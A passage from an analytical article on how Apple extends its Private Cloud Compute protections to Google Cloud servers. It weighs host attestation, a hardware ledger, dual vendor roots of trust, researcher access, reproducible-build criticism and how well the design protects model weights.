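Confidential computing normally leaves the host's software out of the trusted computing base, but Apple includes it. Apple requires all the software, from the firmware and the host's operating system to the application, to be open to inspection and to give nobody privileged access.

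This control is aimed at a Google administrator who attacks the confidential virtual machine from the host, for example through a side channel. If the administrator installs an altered hypervisor to do this, the host's measurements should change and Apple's devices should refuse the machine. The control should also hinder someone who opens the server, because both TEE.fail and DDRop required control of the host's software as well as physical access.

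Amazon also removed its operators' access to the host, but it wrote the host software alone and signs the attestation itself. Apple helped to write Google's host software and can see what is in it. The disadvantage is that Apple has much more code to check. Google can usually update a host at any time, but a new version for PCC presumably needs Apple's approval first.

### The hardware ledger

Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in PCC. Nobody can delete or change an entry without leaving evidence, so Google could not briefly add a specially prepared machine and then erase the record undetected.

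Apple intends the ledger to reduce the risk of supply-chain attacks, in which someone replaces or alters hardware before it goes into service. Like a list of approved processors, it should also stop an outsider who has extracted a key from their own server. The ledger is less useful against a technician who alters a machine after Apple has accepted it, because the machine's entry stays valid.

The ledger's reliability also depends on the people who fill it in. InfoQ writes that Apple tracks every component independently of Google's attestation, but Apple claims less than that in its announcement and doesn't explain who records the machines or whether its own staff are present when Google installs them.

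### Two vendors and one stolen key

For any component that could leak users' data if someone took it over, Apple requires attestation based on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A thief with one vendor's key then still lacks the other. If each vendor has a 2% chance of losing a key in a given year, and the two losses are independent, the chance that both lose one is

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004

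or one in 2,500. These percentages are only illustrative, and the calculation fails if the same person can get at both keys.

Apple doesn't say which vendors vouch for which component. Suppose that Intel vouches for the confidential virtual machine and Google, through its Titan chip, vouches for the host. Suppose also that someone has extracted an Intel attestation key and uses it to present an unprotected server as a protected one. The table shows how three attackers would fare.

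| Check | Outsider using his own server | Google technician who altered the host software on a listed machine | Google acting as a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's signature on the virtual machine's measurements | Passes, because he forged it | Passes, because he forged it | Passes, with a key from one of its own processors |
| Apple's approval of the software | Passes, because the false report names an approved version | Passes for the same reason | Passes for the same reason |
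| NVIDIA's report on the GPU | May pass with a report from a genuine GPU elsewhere | Passes | Passes |
| Titan's report on the host | Fails | Fails | Passes if Google certifies a false report |
| Hardware ledger | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Result | Apple's devices refuse the server | Apple's devices refuse the server | Apple's devices may accept it |

If the outsider had stolen a Titan key instead, the Titan check would pass, but the Intel check would fail and the ledger would still stop him.

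The design is weakest against Google itself, because Google is both one of the vendors and the owner of the machines. InfoQ concludes that an attacker who compromises only one of Intel, NVIDIA and Google cannot break the chain. This is reasonable for an outsider who obtains one company's keys, but Google already controls Titan and its staff can open the servers. If Google repeated TEE.fail's extraction of an Intel key on the processors PCC uses, both Intel's and Google's checks could pass.

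A technician might also get around Titan without stealing a key. Google Cloud acknowledges that an attacker can evade a security chip outside the processor by tampering with the slow connection that carries the firmware. Google's remedy is Caliptra, a root of trust built into the processor or GPU. Neither Apple nor Google mentions Caliptra in its announcement about PCC. Google does describe other protections against a dishonest technician, such as motherboards without debugging ports and signals that report when someone connects or removes a device.

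### Containing a malicious request

Apple's other additions are meant to protect against a remote attacker who sends PCC a request containing malformed data, hoping to trigger a bug and take over the program that reads it.

Apple's servers read the incoming network data for each request in a separate process, with its own restricted view of the system. An attacker who takes over this process should not be able to see anyone else's request. The software that runs the model serves many people, so Apple restarts it frequently. An attacker who takes over that software loses access at the next restart and has to break in again.

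Each server keeps the keys that prove its identity in a separate confidential virtual machine, which receives no input from outside. An attacker who breaks into Apple's model-serving software might be able to use a key while inside, but should not be able to copy it and impersonate the server later, as an attacker could at first in WhatsApp's service. The separation protects less against someone recording the memory bus, since TEE.fail recovered keys from inside a confidential virtual machine that way.

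### What outsiders can inspect

Apple promises to publish every binary (finished program) that runs on PCC's machines at Google, along with tools for studying them. Researchers in its bounty programme, which pays for reports of security flaws, should also get access to live servers in a research mode. By comparison, NCC Group could only read documents and interview engineers when it reviewed Amazon's Nitro System.

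Public inspection has already uncovered a security flaw in the software for Apple's own servers. In 2024, Apple published a research environment that lets anyone run the PCC software on a Mac. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how a researcher used it to find the flaw, which was in the program that prepares a PCC server at startup. The flaw let someone who controlled the server's configuration write files with full administrator rights and send the server's operating records to their own computer. Apple paid the researcher $150,000.

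This is good evidence that outsiders inspect the software and report what they find. But the flaw was in code that Apple had approved and published, so a phone checking such a server's attestation would have found the expected software. According to Sentry, one safeguard that could have prevented the attack was an empty function, which anyone reading the published source could have noticed.

The result doesn't apply directly to Google's machines. A Mac can run software written for Apple's chips, but it cannot reproduce an Intel server with NVIDIA GPUs and a Titan chip, which is probably why Apple is offering access to live servers. A server in research mode may also behave differently from one that handles customers' requests.

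### What Apple has published since June

Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, gave more detail at the Confidential Computing Summit in June. According to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), he presented four levels of security for AI in the cloud:

- **Level 0** relies mostly on the provider's policies.
- **Level 1** adds sealed environments that outsiders can audit, measured startup and tamper-resistant logs.
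- **Level 2** adds public verification, anonymous logins and protection against targeting.
- **Level 3** adds defences against sophisticated side channels and altered hardware, and reduces the trust that users must place in the cloud provider.

Apple wrote this scale, so it is more useful as a list of controls than as an independent grade. Google supplies one of the roots of trust and guards the buildings, so Converge Digest's claim that the expansion "does not transfer trust to Google Cloud" is too strong.

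Apple planned to update its Security Guide, the technical manual for researchers, later in 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, compared two versions of the guide's contents page. The newer version lists chapters on agents, image generation and speech, but no entry mentions Google Cloud, and the entry on the hardware root of trust still refers to custom-built servers. One new component may keep a limited amount of information between requests in a conversation, so researchers will have to check how Apple reconciles this with stateless computation.

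Apple also publishes audits of how it prepares and checks PCC servers. The latest one it lists covers the year to 30 April 2026, which ended before the announcement about Google. The auditors give no opinion on Apple's AI services.

In June Apple said that PCC on Google Cloud would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during the summer preview. It didn't say which protections were missing at the start. Christoffel (2026) reported in *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* that by 6 July some apps on iOS 26, the released version of the iPhone's software, were already asking for permission to send data to Google Cloud. Some people may therefore have used the service before all the protections were in place.

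The new Siri, Apple's voice assistant, entered public beta in September. Observer's *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Opens Siri AI to App Developers* (2026) reported in November that Apple's most capable cloud model was running in Google Cloud with an extension of PCC's protections. Apple does not appear to have announced that the full set of protections is in place.

### The criticism over reproducible builds

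A security blogger at flyingpenguin objects in *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* that Apple offers no reproducible build, so outsiders cannot check that the running software was built from the published source code.

The objection is fair, because Apple promises in its announcement to publish binaries but not a way to rebuild them, which leaves the same gap as at WhatsApp. Google says the host software is open source, but this has the same limit unless outsiders can compile it and get the same measurement. Still, publishing the binaries makes it risky for Apple to hide something, because researchers can keep copies and study them for years.

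flyingpenguin goes too far in claiming that Trail of Bits audited "the same stack" at WhatsApp. Both services depend on NVIDIA's confidential computing, but WhatsApp's ran on AMD processors and H100 GPUs, not on Intel processors and the newer Blackwell GPUs.

The blogger also counts the lack of reproducible builds separately from the eight high-severity findings at WhatsApp, although it was one of the eight. Not all of the other seven involved incomplete measurements; some let an attacker reuse old reports or use processors whose keys had already leaked.

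Most of the serious findings in the WhatsApp audit concerned Meta's software and the way it used attestation. Apple could make similar mistakes on Intel hardware, but the audit isn't evidence that it has. Outsiders could look for such mistakes through the research access Apple has promised.

### Does the design protect the weights?

In its announcement, Apple promises to protect users' data but doesn't mention model weights. Some of the controls would help protect both. A Google administrator who cannot read the confidential virtual machine's memory cannot read the weights there either. The host checks, the ledger and the second root of trust make it harder to trick the system into using an unprotected machine.

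To protect the weights from the moment they reach Google, Apple would also have to withhold the decryption key from any server that fails these checks. Apple doesn't say in its announcement whether it does this. It may have less to hide from Google than Anthropic has from its providers, because Google helped build the models.

Other controls do little to protect model weights. A server can delete a user's request after answering it, but it needs the weights to answer the next one. Anonymous routing doesn't hinder someone trying to steal the model either.

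One compromised machine can also expose a much larger share of a model's weights than of users' requests. Suppose PCC spreads requests evenly over 10,000 servers, each with a full copy of the model, and an attacker takes over one of them. The attacker sees about 0.01% of the requests but can copy all the weights. If Apple instead splits the model evenly over eight servers, the attacker gets an eighth of the weights from one server and must take over the other seven to get the rest. Apple has not published either server count. A developer protecting weights therefore needs stricter control over each machine than PCC needs to protect any single user's data.

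A developer could adapt Apple's design by having its own key service make the checks that the iPhone makes. Before releasing the key to the weights, the service would require valid reports from two vendors, approved host software and an entry in the ledger. The developer would also have to decide what to show researchers. It could publish the loader and the host software, and put a small stand-in model on the research servers so that nobody there could copy the real one.

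Sandhu asked what would happen if a government ordered Google to hand over data, since Apple might have fought such an order in court. An order to alter the host software would be hard to carry out secretly, because the measurements would change. But a government could demand physical access to a machine already in the ledger, and Apple's published controls are weakest against that kind of access.

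### What a smaller developer can get

Apple reported revenue of $114.5 billion for the three months to 26 September 2026, according to Observer. Few companies can offer Google as much business or prestige. Krstić said Apple had refused to lower its security requirements for the move, and Google worked with Apple on new host software. Neither company has disclosed the price. The often-quoted $5 billion figure for their wider partnership is an outside analyst's estimate.

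Apple also had the engineers to do its share of the work. Five of its groups, from security and privacy to operating systems and machine learning, wrote the announcement, and it had already run PCC on its own chips for two years. Unlike most AI developers, Apple also controls the devices that check the servers.

Anthropic, a very large customer, has some bargaining power too. But a developer that urgently needs computers may not be able to wait while its provider rewrites the host software. A small company renting a few servers would have little chance of getting Google to change anything.

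It can still rent some of the same components. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced a preview of confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs in every Google Cloud region that has the ordinary version. These machines use AMD processors, so they are a different product from the one Apple uses, which relies on Intel TDX. Google also released open-source software that encrypts prompts on the customer's device and decrypts them only inside an attested server.

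InfoQ writes that any customer can use this software to build the same encrypted pipeline. That is true of the path the prompts take, but the software doesn't include a hardware ledger, published host software or a second vendor's signature.

Customers of Confidential Space, Google's service for companies that want to combine sensitive data, can have Intel rather than Google check the attestation. Lugani and Narjala say that this check can happen before the customer's encryption keys are released. The service also supports NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, and a developer could withhold the key to its model's weights until the check succeeded. This would prevent Google from approving a bad report on its own. But if the report comes from an Intel processor, its signature depends on Intel's keys, so an attacker who has extracted one of them could deceive Intel as well.
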